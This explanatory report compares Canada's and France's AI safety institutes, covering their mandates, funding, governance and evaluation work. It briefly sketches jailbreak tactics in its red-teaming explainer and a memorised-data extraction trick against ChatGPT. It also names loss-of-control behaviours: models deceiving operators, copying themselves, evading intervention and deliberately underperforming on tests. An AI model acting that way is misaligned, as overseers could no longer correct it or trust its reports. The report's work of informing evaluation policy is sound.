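# Canada's and France's AI safety institutes: mandates, model testing and coordination

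## What a national AI evaluation institute does and how the first ones began

A national AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, works on better ways to test them, and reports its findings to ministers, other agencies and sometimes the public. Many were originally called "AI safety institutes". The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Canada and France launched theirs a little over a year later.

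### Why governments wanted to run their own tests

In 2023 most of the evidence about what a new AI model could do, and how dangerous it might be, came from the company that had built it. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of that work took place inside the big AI companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. A company that has spent heavily on a model also has an interest in test results that let it launch. In the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to stop developers "marking their own homework".

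The founding paper gave other reasons. Companies had no common standard for their safety research, so even honest results might be hard to compare. Competition law and trade secrets limited what companies could tell each other, and a public body could act as a go-between. Some tests also require secret information that only governments hold, such as unpublished facts about nerve agents, which a tester needs to judge whether a model's advice on them would help an attacker.

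Governments were poorly equipped to do this work. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's first chair, recalled in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the technology department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. About a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) restated the argument in October 2026 and warned against relying on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence ought to be available. A month earlier, President Trump had asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. In November, his administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

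### Advanced models, evaluations and red-teaming

An advanced model, or frontier model, is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the best of its time. The model behind ChatGPT was advanced when OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022, but it is weak by current standards. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that people disputed the term. It also extended its institute's remit slightly beyond these models, to narrow systems, built for a single task, that could do a lot of harm.

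An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. To find out whether a model could help someone break into computer systems, testers might build a practice network with twenty known weaknesses, give the model a fixed set of tools and a time limit, and count how many weaknesses it exploits. They can then compare the result with that of an older model or a human expert.

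The British institute began with four areas to evaluate:

- abilities that criminals or weapon-makers could use, for example in hacking, biology or chemistry
- effects on society, among them biased outputs, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a system's safeguards and of its security
- loss of control, meaning signs that a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or get round human attempts to intervene

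Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. It can form part of an evaluation, but it differs from other testing because the tester acts as an opponent. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the tester might ask again while posing as a novelist doing research, then ask in Welsh, then split the request into thirty harmless-looking questions, and record which approach worked. The British plan for testing safeguards included both manual and automated attacks of this kind.

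A reassuring result from either kind of test is weaker evidence than an alarming one. If a model fails to break into the practice network, it may be harmless, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time. The British founding paper listed evaluators underestimating models as a research problem, and warned that tests might never establish the full limits of what a system can do. That is one good reason for an institute not to certify models as safe. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, told its members that the institute intended its evaluations as early warnings, not as labels of "safe" or "unsafe".

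### How an institute differs from a regulator and a standards body

These institutes belong to the state and test products, but they are not regulators. The difference is what can happen after a test. The Associated Press report uses cars as a comparison. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, drives cars with crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards. A regulator can typically also order a company to change or withdraw a product, and fine it for refusing.

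An institute of the British type can test a model but cannot block its release. The UK government stated that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for any decision to release a model. If its testers found that a model gave real help to someone growing a dangerous virus, they could tell the company, ministers and, where it was safe to do so, allied governments. The company would still decide whether to launch, unless another authority had the legal power to stop it. The institute's influence therefore depends on the quality of its evidence and on who is willing to act on it. It also needs developers' cooperation because, as the founding paper acknowledged, its work would depend on access to their systems.

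A standards body, by contrast, writes down agreed methods, such as how to measure a property or what to document, so that many organisations work in the same way. Its standards are usually voluntary, though a law or a contract can make them binding. The American AI institute is part of a standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is an agency of the US Commerce Department. The institute therefore both runs its own evaluations and helps to write guidance for other organisations' evaluations. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the institute's draft practices for measuring "uplift", which is how much better people do at a task, often a dangerous one, with a model's help than without it.

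### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute with the same chair and researchers. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute's first task was to prepare to test the powerful models that ministers expected in 2024, before their developers released them.

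The summit gave the project diplomatic support. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks, according to the AI Safety Institute's third progress report. UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute* reports that participants also had a common ambition to invest in public testing capacity and to share evaluation results with other countries where relevant.

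The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at around the same time as Britain, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* traces both institutes to the Bletchley meeting. Under President Biden, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the US institute. By mid-2024, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the European Union had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The British institute was still small, with two dozen researchers in February 2024 by its own count (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

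Several such bodies were now at work, and they risked duplicating each other's efforts and producing results that no other country could use. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a short text on cooperation, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Canada and France both signed, although neither had an institute yet.

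The signatories of the May 2024 statement "articulate our shared ambition" to develop an international network of institutes. They list steps that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging evaluations or building them together, and sharing information about models "as appropriate", but they set no budget or deadline. Their most practical aim is to try to make their technical approaches complementary and interoperable, so that testers in one country could interpret another's results. The UK government went further in its press release, saying that nations had "committed" to launch the network. The Atlantic Council wrote that the statement established it, though the network did not begin until later that year.

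### What the new names signalled

Both founding institutes have since been renamed, the British one first. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on "bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

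Kyle insisted in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that security had been the focus from the start. They were partly right. The government dropped biased outputs and systemic discrimination, which the founding paper of 2023 had listed among the things to evaluate, but it kept the concern about loss of control. A ministerial statement of 24 February, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, mentioned possible risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In a letter of the same date to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, however, Kyle (2025) explained the new name by citing only the weapons, hacking and crime risks.

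The meaning of "security" had also shifted. In 2023 the government had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers, and AI safety as preventing harm from AI. By those definitions, much of the renamed institute's work is still safety work. Critics thought the word now suggested a more military purpose. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) cited the new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence, where AI Now believes the technology's own weaknesses threaten national security.

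The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators and that the centre would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, found the language "somewhat contradictory" and read the change as a move from safety to secure innovation.

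The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained commercial and diplomatic duties, including assessing rival countries' AI and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties changed whom the centre was meant to serve, whereas the British government had narrowed the list of harms its institute covered. By March 2026, the centre's focus areas began with spreading AI through the US economy, followed by promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026).

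The US centre has since changed its name again, and NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name matches the wording of an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The centre's list of tasks is almost word for word the one from June 2025.

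The centre's circumstances have changed more than its tasks. ABC News reported that in November 2026 it had funding of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it might bring the centre more prominence and money. Early supporters justified such institutes by their independence from AI companies but said little about independence from politicians.

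The name changes have made the Canadian and American acronyms easy to confuse. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is abbreviated as CAISI. The American centre used the same acronym from June 2025 until autumn 2026, and its current one, CAISSI, differs by only one letter. Older American publications keep the old acronym. For example, NIST still lists a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model from June 2026, in which CAISI means the American centre.

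Canada's AI safety institute, led by the federal industry department, launched in November 2024. France launched INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of artificial intelligence, in January 2025. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly direct it.

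## Canada's institute: mandate, money and organisation

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is an office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. Its mandate comes from an April 2024 budget allocation, a minister's announcement in November 2024 and the goals on its web page. More than half of its original budget goes to an outside organisation that funds researchers. A national AI strategy gave it more tasks and money in June 2026.

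### From a budget line to an institute

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, first showed interest in a Canadian AI safety institute in an interview at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The April 2024 federal budget allocated C$50 million to set one up, according to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), published by the business news site The Logic. Champagne launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024, a week before its foreign counterparts met in San Francisco.

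The institute's C$50 million was to last five years. It came from a C$2.4 billion package for AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), and made up about 2% of the total.

Champagne justified the spending on economic grounds, arguing that people who feel AI is safe will use it and that wider use will make the country more productive. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR, 2024) made the same case at the launch, citing studies in which a lack of confidence kept many Canadian businesses from using AI. The evidence for this is mixed. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026) cites a survey that ranks Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. But it also cites official statistics in which 78% of firms that do not use AI see no benefit in it for their goods or services,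 a view that a safety institute can do little to change.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute states on its web page that its goal is to advance "the science of AI safety" with international partners, so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. It names two groups of risks. Criminals can use synthetic content (AI-generated text, sound or images) for impersonation and fraud, and some AI systems may be dangerous in themselves or hinder human oversight. Testing appears further down the page, as one of several kinds of government project. By contrast, *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a body that exists to evaluate advanced models and develop ways of testing them.

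Both descriptions have some basis. A senior official told Hemmadi at the launch that the mandate included testing models, but that Ottawa had not yet decided which risks to check for or whether to seek access to models before release. The British institute, by contrast, had started with pre-release testing.

### No act of Parliament

No statute appears to define the institute. The launch announcement, the institute's page and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister's answers in the House of Commons, all describe an office within a department and cite no law that establishes it. When the institute opened, the government also had a bill in committee, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which it presented as a separate part of its AI policy. The bill was stalled there and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended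 in January 2025. In the safety chapter of its 2026 strategy, the government promises new laws on privacy and online safety, but none for the institute.

A minister can change the institute's task without a vote in Parliament, by publishing a new strategy or giving its staff different work. The American commerce secretary remade the US institute in a similar way in 2025. Canada's institute also has no legal safeguard against political pressure, such as a director with a fixed term or a duty to publish its findings. Parliament has to approve the department's spending, but no law guarantees the institute a share.

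The institute has no powers of its own and cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on agreements, such as its memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. It does not always sign these agreements in its own name. The parties to its memorandum with Australia are the two countries' industry departments.

Creating an office is much quicker than passing a law. Champagne opened the institute seven months after the budget, whereas the AI bill he introduced in 2022 never passed.

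### Who does the work

Three organisations share the work. ISED leads through a dedicated office that oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. CIFAR, a charity that has run Canada's national programme of AI research since 2017, manages the "applied and investigator-led" stream, in which researchers propose the projects. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal government's research agency, carries out projects that the government directs.

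CIFAR's share is C$27 million, or 54% of the original budget. That leaves C$23 million over five years, an average of C$4.6 million a year, for ISED's office and the NRC's projects together. The launch documents give no further breakdown.

ISED's legal arrangements with CIFAR and the NRC also differ. ISED pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement, the usual federal contract for funding an outside body for a stated purpose. It needs only a memorandum of understanding with the NRC, which is already part of the government. In practice, ISED can redirect the NRC's work fairly easily, but it has given CIFAR much of the choice of how to spend its money.

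CIFAR passes much of its money to Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii (Edmonton), Mila (Montréal) and Vector (Toronto). Hemmadi reported that CIFAR subsidises the institutes so that they can hire staff scientists to work on safety, and that it also funds joint projects among researchers across the country.

### How each stream chooses its projects

In the CIFAR stream, the Canadian institute identifies broad priorities and researchers apply with ideas that fit them. A research council made up of researchers and representatives of CIFAR, the NRC and the three national institutes guides the programme. CIFAR publicly advertised three further seats on the council. According to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), the council was to use the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI as its first guide to priorities. Yoshua Bengio,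 the founder of Mila, leads that report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit.

Under this method, specialists judge specialist work. It also gives the three national institutes a say in a programme that pays their own researchers. This kind of overlap is common in research funding, especially in a field as small as AI safety, and the three open seats bring in at least some people from outside the institutes.

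CIFAR offers two main kinds of grant. Catalyst Grants fund risky ideas that could have large benefits. Solution Networks fund groups of researchers to work together on one problem for a longer period.

The NRC's projects are based on what the government wants to know. At the launch, ministers gave as examples cybersecurity and work with other countries' institutes, including joint tests of models. ISED has described no open competition for this stream. Two researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, expected some of its projects to be secret (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024, *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*). Secrecy would make sense for work on cyber-attacks, but it would also make this half of the programme harder for outsiders to judge.

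### What the money has paid for

By late 2025 the institute had started at least 25 projects: ten Catalyst Grants, two Solution Networks and 13 projects at the NRC. The count comes from the ISED briefing note, which is dated September 2025 but covers events up to November.

One of the Solution Networks brings researchers together to study how the justice system can deal with synthetic content. A court could convict an innocent person because of a recorded confession that software generated, and the defence can now claim that a real recording is fake, so judges need some way to tell which recordings are real. The network began in November 2025, and ISED reported no results from it in the note.

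The second network, which began in the same month, works on dialect bias. Language models learn mostly from standard written forms of a language, so they may misunderstand people who write or speak differently, or treat them worse. A model that sorts job applications, for example, might mark down a capable applicant for using the grammar of a regional dialect. The researchers aim to help build models that are safer and fairer for linguistic minorities. ISED gave no findings for this project either.

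The NRC's 13 projects include work on detecting deepfakes, making robots safe in automated workplaces, and the risks of autonomous AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Other projects develop benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. The benchmark work is the closest to the British institute's testing, because evaluators need good tasks to measure anything.

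The first Catalyst Grants, which CIFAR announced in June 2025, cover misinformation, models that act in line with human values, and safety in real-world use. In the note, ISED lists topics for all 25 projects but no results. The grants were only a few months old, so nobody can yet judge the programme by its findings. The institute has also published little in its own name. It published its first blog post, on what evaluators should report about their tests, in July 2026, some 20 months after the launch. Before that, it had helped to write an international research agenda on synthetic content, released in July 2025, and had published results from a joint test with other institutes.

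### Which risks come first

ISED gave the institute three research priorities for 2025–26: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how these systems work and interact with the real world, and developing new techniques to make them safer. By the time of the briefing note, the institute had begun work on all three.

These priorities are broad enough to include almost any safety project, so they do not settle what the institute should focus on, which people were already arguing about before it opened. Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of government affairs, wanted it to concentrate on "real-world risk and applications". She told Hemmadi that testing takes a start-up time and money, and that companies would be more willing to take part if the tests covered what their customers ask about, such as privacy, security and bias. She also wanted governments to recognise one another's assessments, so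 that companies would not have to repeat the same test in each country.

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs argued nearly the reverse, that the institute should focus on the most severe global risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI or misusing it on a large scale, because countries can deal with these only together. They also wanted part of the money to go to research on governance questions, such as who should decide whether a company may develop a system with dangerous abilities and how governments should respond together in an emergency.

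Elissa Strome, who leads the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said the programme would study immediate problems such as bias and disinformation, which needed urgent work, but could not ignore the possibility that AI threatens human existence.

The projects so far lean towards immediate problems that people already face, such as deepfakes, misinformation, evidence in court and dialect bias. The work on autonomous agents is closer to what da Mota and Cass-Beggs had in mind, as is a C$1 million partnership with the British institute on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Their governance questions have had less attention. The court project has a legal side, and in March 2026 CIFAR announced more than C$1 million for "sociotechnical" challenges in AI safety, which arise from how people and institutions use a system as well as from its design. But none of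 the topics in ISED's note concerns who should be allowed to build dangerous systems.

This balance is partly a result of letting researchers propose the projects, because the programme then tends to follow what Canadian researchers already study. CIFAR said at the outset that it would build on their existing work on disinformation, health care and privacy. A government that wanted more work on loss of control could ask the NRC for it directly.

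### The expansion of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Mark Carney, the prime minister, launched a national AI strategy, "AI for All". In it, the government promises C$50 million to expand the institute so that it can track emerging risks, advance technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The Prime Minister's Office (2026) mentioned only the evaluations in its announcement. Testing was a secondary part of the institute's mandate in 2024, but it had now become the government's main public reason for increasing the institute's funding.

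The word "expand" suggests that this money comes on top of the original C$50 million, which would double the total to C$100 million. The government did not say in the strategy's safety chapter how many years the new money must last or how ISED, CIFAR and the NRC will divide it. If CIFAR receives 54% again, most of the increase will pay for more grants, and the institute's ability to test models will grow much less than its budget.

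The institute is still a minor item in Canada's AI spending. *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety* (Stan, 2026) puts the whole strategy at C$2.3 billion, so the institute's share is again about 2%. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026), published by the technology news site BetaKit, reported that the government promised C$130 million, well over twice the institute's share, to help researchers turn their discoveries into businesses. The government also promised about 70 more research posts at the national institutes. Stan criticised the strategy for giving no firm timetable for safety regulation. Without such rules, the institute can publish an evaluation that finds serious faults in a model, but no AI safety regulator exists to act on it.

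The strategy also includes a certification programme to help Canadians recognise trustworthy AI products. The government does not assign the programme to the institute in that document. If it did, the institute would become more like a product inspector and would have to give the kind of approval that its British counterpart has avoided.

The federal budget followed in early November 2026. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) reported funding for digital regulation and AI governance, a category much broader than the institute. The opening list of new measures in the Government of Canada's *Chapter 5* (2026), the budget's chapter on safety and sovereignty, covers defence, online safety and disaster preparedness, but not AI model testing.

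The institute now answers to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, instead of the innovation minister who launched it. Its own page lists no director or staff count.

### Is the institute too small?

The original budget averages C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7–8 million. The British institute has about ten times as much, around US$80 million, judging by the Associated Press's comparison of it with the American centre. Britain has about 1.7 times as many people as Canada, so it spends about six times as much per person.

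If Canada spreads the new C$50 million over five years, its spending will rise to about C$20 million a year, roughly a fifth of the British budget. Comparing staff numbers would be more useful, because testing depends on skilled people, but Canada has published no figure comparable to Britain's.

The way Canada spends its money widens its gap with Britain in testing. After CIFAR's share, C$4.6 million a year remained for the policy office, the foreign partnerships and all the NRC's projects. Britain's institute also pays for outside research, but it has built a large technical team of its own. An institute needs staff who can start work on a new model within days of its release, and a university researcher with a two-year grant to study dialect bias can't fill that role.

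Supporters reply that Canada is building on its strengths. At the launch, the government said Canada had 10% of the world's top-tier AI researchers, the second-largest share of any country. In BetaKit's *CIFAR leader expects CAISI to help inform AI policy in Canada*, Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who specialises in AI, praised Ottawa for drawing on existing strengths. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs argued that Canada is unlikely to produce the next OpenAI, because the next generation of general-purpose models may cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. They said it could still lead in checking such systems and in designing smaller ones that are safe from the start.

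This is a good argument for funding research, but a weaker one for leaving testing to other countries. Canada would not need a large testing team to invent a better method of testing whether a model is hiding its abilities, and the method would be as valuable to Britain as to Canada. If it left testing to others, however, Canada would learn about a dangerous model only if a partner had tested it and was willing to share the result.

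Ottawa seems to accept part of both arguments. When it renewed its partnership with Britain in October 2026, it described the arrangement as combining Canada's strengths in research with British expertise in testing (ISED, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Yet four months earlier it had promised money for Canada's institute to run its own evaluations. How many the institute can run will depend on how much of the new C$50 million pays for testers.

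## France's institute: mandate and member bodies

INESIA is a partnership of four existing French public bodies: a cybersecurity agency, a research institute, a testing laboratory and a technical team that helps regulators. It is not a separate legal entity. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE) steer it together. The work it presented in December 2026 was about AI's risks to national security.

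### From a proposed authority to a partnership

Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, wrote an early plan for a French institute, *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, after Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced theirs in late 2023. The think tank warned that France was now behind and proposed a French AI authority that would test the most advanced systems and help companies manage their risks. As a first step, it wanted the government to open an evaluation centre in 2024 by bringing together the bodies that already did such work.

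The government announced a "National Centre for AI evaluation" that year. On 31 January 2025, it opened INESIA, whose name also covers security. The design resembles the think tank's first step because the government pooled existing bodies and created no new authority.

Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated the institute six days before the Paris AI summit week began. According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), the economy ministry argued that France needed tools to make AI secure if it wanted people to use the technology in medicine, education and industry. The ministry also wanted France to play a full part in the international network of institutes.

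The French government called INESIA "a first in Europe" in *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025). That is true of the European Union at best, since Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier.

### An institute with no legal structure

The government set up INESIA "without creating a new legal structure", according to Campus France. A body of this kind normally can't hire anyone, own equipment or sign a contract in its own name, so INESIA's researchers and engineers come from its four members. A member also has to buy or lend any extra computers a test needs, and a member or a ministry presumably has to sign any confidentiality agreement a developer wants before sharing a model.

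INESIA's cost is hard to establish for the same reason. LNE (2025), the testing laboratory among the four members, wrote at the launch that the institute had support from France 2030, but gave no amount. The French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology (2025), which Inria, the research institute among the members, manages for the state, describes France 2030 as a national investment plan worth €54 billion over five years. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, described INESIA's organisation and plans in December 2026 in its *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, but gave no budget or staff count. Calculating what France spends on INESIA would require adding up the hours and equipment that all four members put into it. Canada's institute is small, but has its own line in a federal budget.

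This arrangement let the government start with teams that already knew their work, but every member also has other duties. If a cyber-attack shut down several French hospitals, ANSSI would need its best people to respond, even if INESIA had planned a test for that week.

Responsibility is also spread across several bodies. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN, the regulators' technical team, published the cybersecurity report of December 2026 in their own names, so anyone who finds a mistake in it should contact them. The steering bodies answer for their part through their usual channels. The defence secretariat, SGDSN, acknowledged in its *Rapport d’activité 2024* that every public administration owes citizens an account of what it does.

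### What each member brings

**ANSSI** is the national cybersecurity agency and part of the SGDSN. It helps protect the computer systems of the state and of essential services, so its staff know how real attackers work. That knowledge helps testers judge whether a model that succeeds in a practice exercise could also succeed against a real target. For the December report, the three bodies tested AI models on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and on a replica of a road tunnel (Boero, 2026, *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*).

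**Inria**, the national research institute for computer science, contributes mainly to methods, which are still immature. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, its deputy director for science, told members of parliament in April 2026 that evaluating models and their security was a "very open" subject. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), he added that researchers had made little progress on guarantees for AI that learns from statistics, including today's language models, and that people would need such guarantees before relying on AI for more serious uses.

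**LNE**, the national laboratory for metrology (the science of measurement) and testing, had worked on AI for more than 15 years by early 2025 and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. It specialises in determining how far a result can be trusted. For example, if a model solves 62 out of 100 tasks one day and 55 the next, evaluators have to work out whether the model got worse, the test changed or the difference was due to chance.

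LNE also offers services to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, a law it may also help the state apply. Testing laboratories in other industries often do both kinds of work, but they need to keep them separate.

**PEReN**, the state's centre of expertise in digital regulation, gives regulators technical expertise they may lack, for example to examine an online platform's algorithms. In INESIA, it can help turn a legal requirement into something a tester can measure.

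On 7 December 2026, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN released PANAME with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which is not a member of INESIA. PANAME is free, open-source software that checks whether a model has retained personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). Retained data can leak. For example, users could at one time make ChatGPT output data it had memorised by getting it to repeat the word "poem". A regulator can use a tool like PANAME to check a company's privacy assurances for itself.

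### A defence secretariat at the head

The SGDSN works for the prime minister and coordinates defence and security policy across ministries. It also prepares the meetings of the defence council, where the president and senior ministers make national security decisions. Emmanuel Macron devoted an entire meeting of this council to AI in October 2026, according to *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026). If INESIA found that a new model could disable a power grid, its findings could reach the president quickly through the SGDSN. The British, American and Canadian institutes, by contrast, all belong to departments for technology, commerce or industry.

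This position affects what INESIA studies. At the launch, the economy ministry talked about trust in medicine and education. By December 2026, ANSSI said all the work on show was meant to adapt the state's response to AI's risks to national security. Marchive (2026) describes the institute's role in much the same way in *IA et sécurité*. A project on dialect bias, like the one Canada's institute funds, would fit poorly into that programme. The members can still study everyday harms outside INESIA, as three of them did with PANAME.

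A defence secretariat also routinely handles secrets, and part of the SGDSN's activity report covers its support for the intelligence services. It can show testers classified information about weapons or attackers that university researchers would never see. However, outsiders cannot check a secret result, and a government can classify a finding simply because it is embarrassing. But INESIA has not kept everything secret, since its members published the cybersecurity report.

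Alexis Bacot, who manages AI projects at the DGE, told the April hearing that the directorate supports AI companies, encourages other businesses to use AI and puts the AI Act into practice. According to the DGE's own survey, 26% of small and medium-sized French firms used AI in 2025, twice the share of the year before. The DGE wants that share to rise and thinks a framework of trust will help. Canada's government made the same economic case for its institute.

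The DGE helps to steer INESIA and also helps French AI companies grow. These roles could conflict if INESIA found a serious flaw in a French model. The SGDSN has no such commercial role and could act as a counterweight. Neither LNE nor ANSSI explains which of the two decides if they disagree.

### From three missions to four areas of work

INESIA began with three missions: to evaluate how reliable AI models are and how well they perform, to make advanced models secure, and to support regulation. At its scientific day on 7 December 2026, nearly two years later, it presented work in four areas:

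- **Cybersecurity:** how much a model could contribute to an attack on a computer system.
- **AI agents:** ANSSI describes this area in exactly the same words as cybersecurity, probably by mistake.
- **Weapons:** what sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry a model gives its users. The French label for this area also covers nuclear, radiological and explosive threats.
- **Information manipulation:** how models respond to the narratives in public debate. A tester could, for example, ask a chatbot about a false story that a foreign government is spreading, and record whether it repeats the story, disputes it or avoids the question.

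The state uses the results in its advice on protecting computer systems, including advice on deploying AI agents, and in its work on detecting foreign information campaigns. The advice is not binding, and in mid-October 2026 Loupia reported that companies' new security duties still depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not yet debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

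INESIA's work also supports the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. Arthur Grimonpont of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, an independent French centre of expertise, listed four such risks at the April hearing. Three match INESIA's areas: manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and cyber-attacks. The fourth arises from worrying behaviour by the models, such as deliberately doing badly in a test or copying themselves across the internet.

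INESIA has no separate heading for that fourth risk. Its work on agents may cover it, since Gerbeau told the same hearing that agents raise questions about loss of control as well as cybersecurity. If that work does not cover it, INESIA is leaving out a risk that Britain's institute has studied from the start.

Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes the publications of 7 December as the institute's first, and as an attempt by a country far behind the United States and China in building models to gain influence through safety. If these were the first, INESIA took 22 months to publish something, slightly longer than Canada's institute took to publish its first blog post. The French output was more substantial because it included a technical report on tests.

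### Plans for 2027

At the same event, INESIA announced five directions for 2027. In the summary by ANSSI they are headings of a few words each, without budgets, deadlines or a list of models to test:

- strengthen evaluation methods
- develop "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods
- follow up the diagnosis of incidents
- build closer ties with other French organisations that evaluate AI
- step up technical cooperation with the institutes in the international network

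The plan for adversarial methods, such as red-teaming, most clearly reflects the SGDSN's influence. "Sovereign" skills are presumably those France can use without depending on a foreign government or company. The best-known advanced models come from the United States and China, so a French agency that wants to use one in a sensitive system has good reason to have its own people attack it first.

Work on incidents would provide evidence about situations that test designers did not anticipate. If an AI agent deletes a company's records, for example, investigators can find out what happened and write a new test for it. The heading does not indicate who would have to report incidents to INESIA, and without reports it would have little to diagnose.

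Closer ties within France would give the institute more people to draw on. The European Commission has already engaged Grimonpont's centre to evaluate the risk of manipulation, which INESIA also studies. France has so few evaluators that having two teams build the same test would be a waste.

### Inria's €13.5 million programme

On 22 September 2026, Inria announced a research programme called "Évaluation de l'IA", with €13.5 million to study how to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. This funding is separate from INESIA's budget. According to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from a documentation service of the French research agency CNRS, Inria runs the programme as part of France 2030 and of its work as the state's programme agency for digital research.

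Inria is therefore one of INESIA's four members and also manages national research programmes that involve many other organisations. At the April hearing, Gerbeau said that INESIA "contributes to" the evaluation programme. He described the programme as just launched, although the public announcement came more than five months later. He did not specify whether INESIA contributes people, research questions or money, or whether it will receive any of the €13.5 million.

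The programme is worth roughly C$20 million, less than the C$27 million that Canada's institute originally gave CIFAR for research. The Canadian research money is part of the institute's own budget, and the industry department sets its broad priorities. INESIA can influence the French research but does not control it, because the funding is outside its budget. If Inria's researchers develop a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, INESIA's testers should benefit quickly, because some of them work for Inria.

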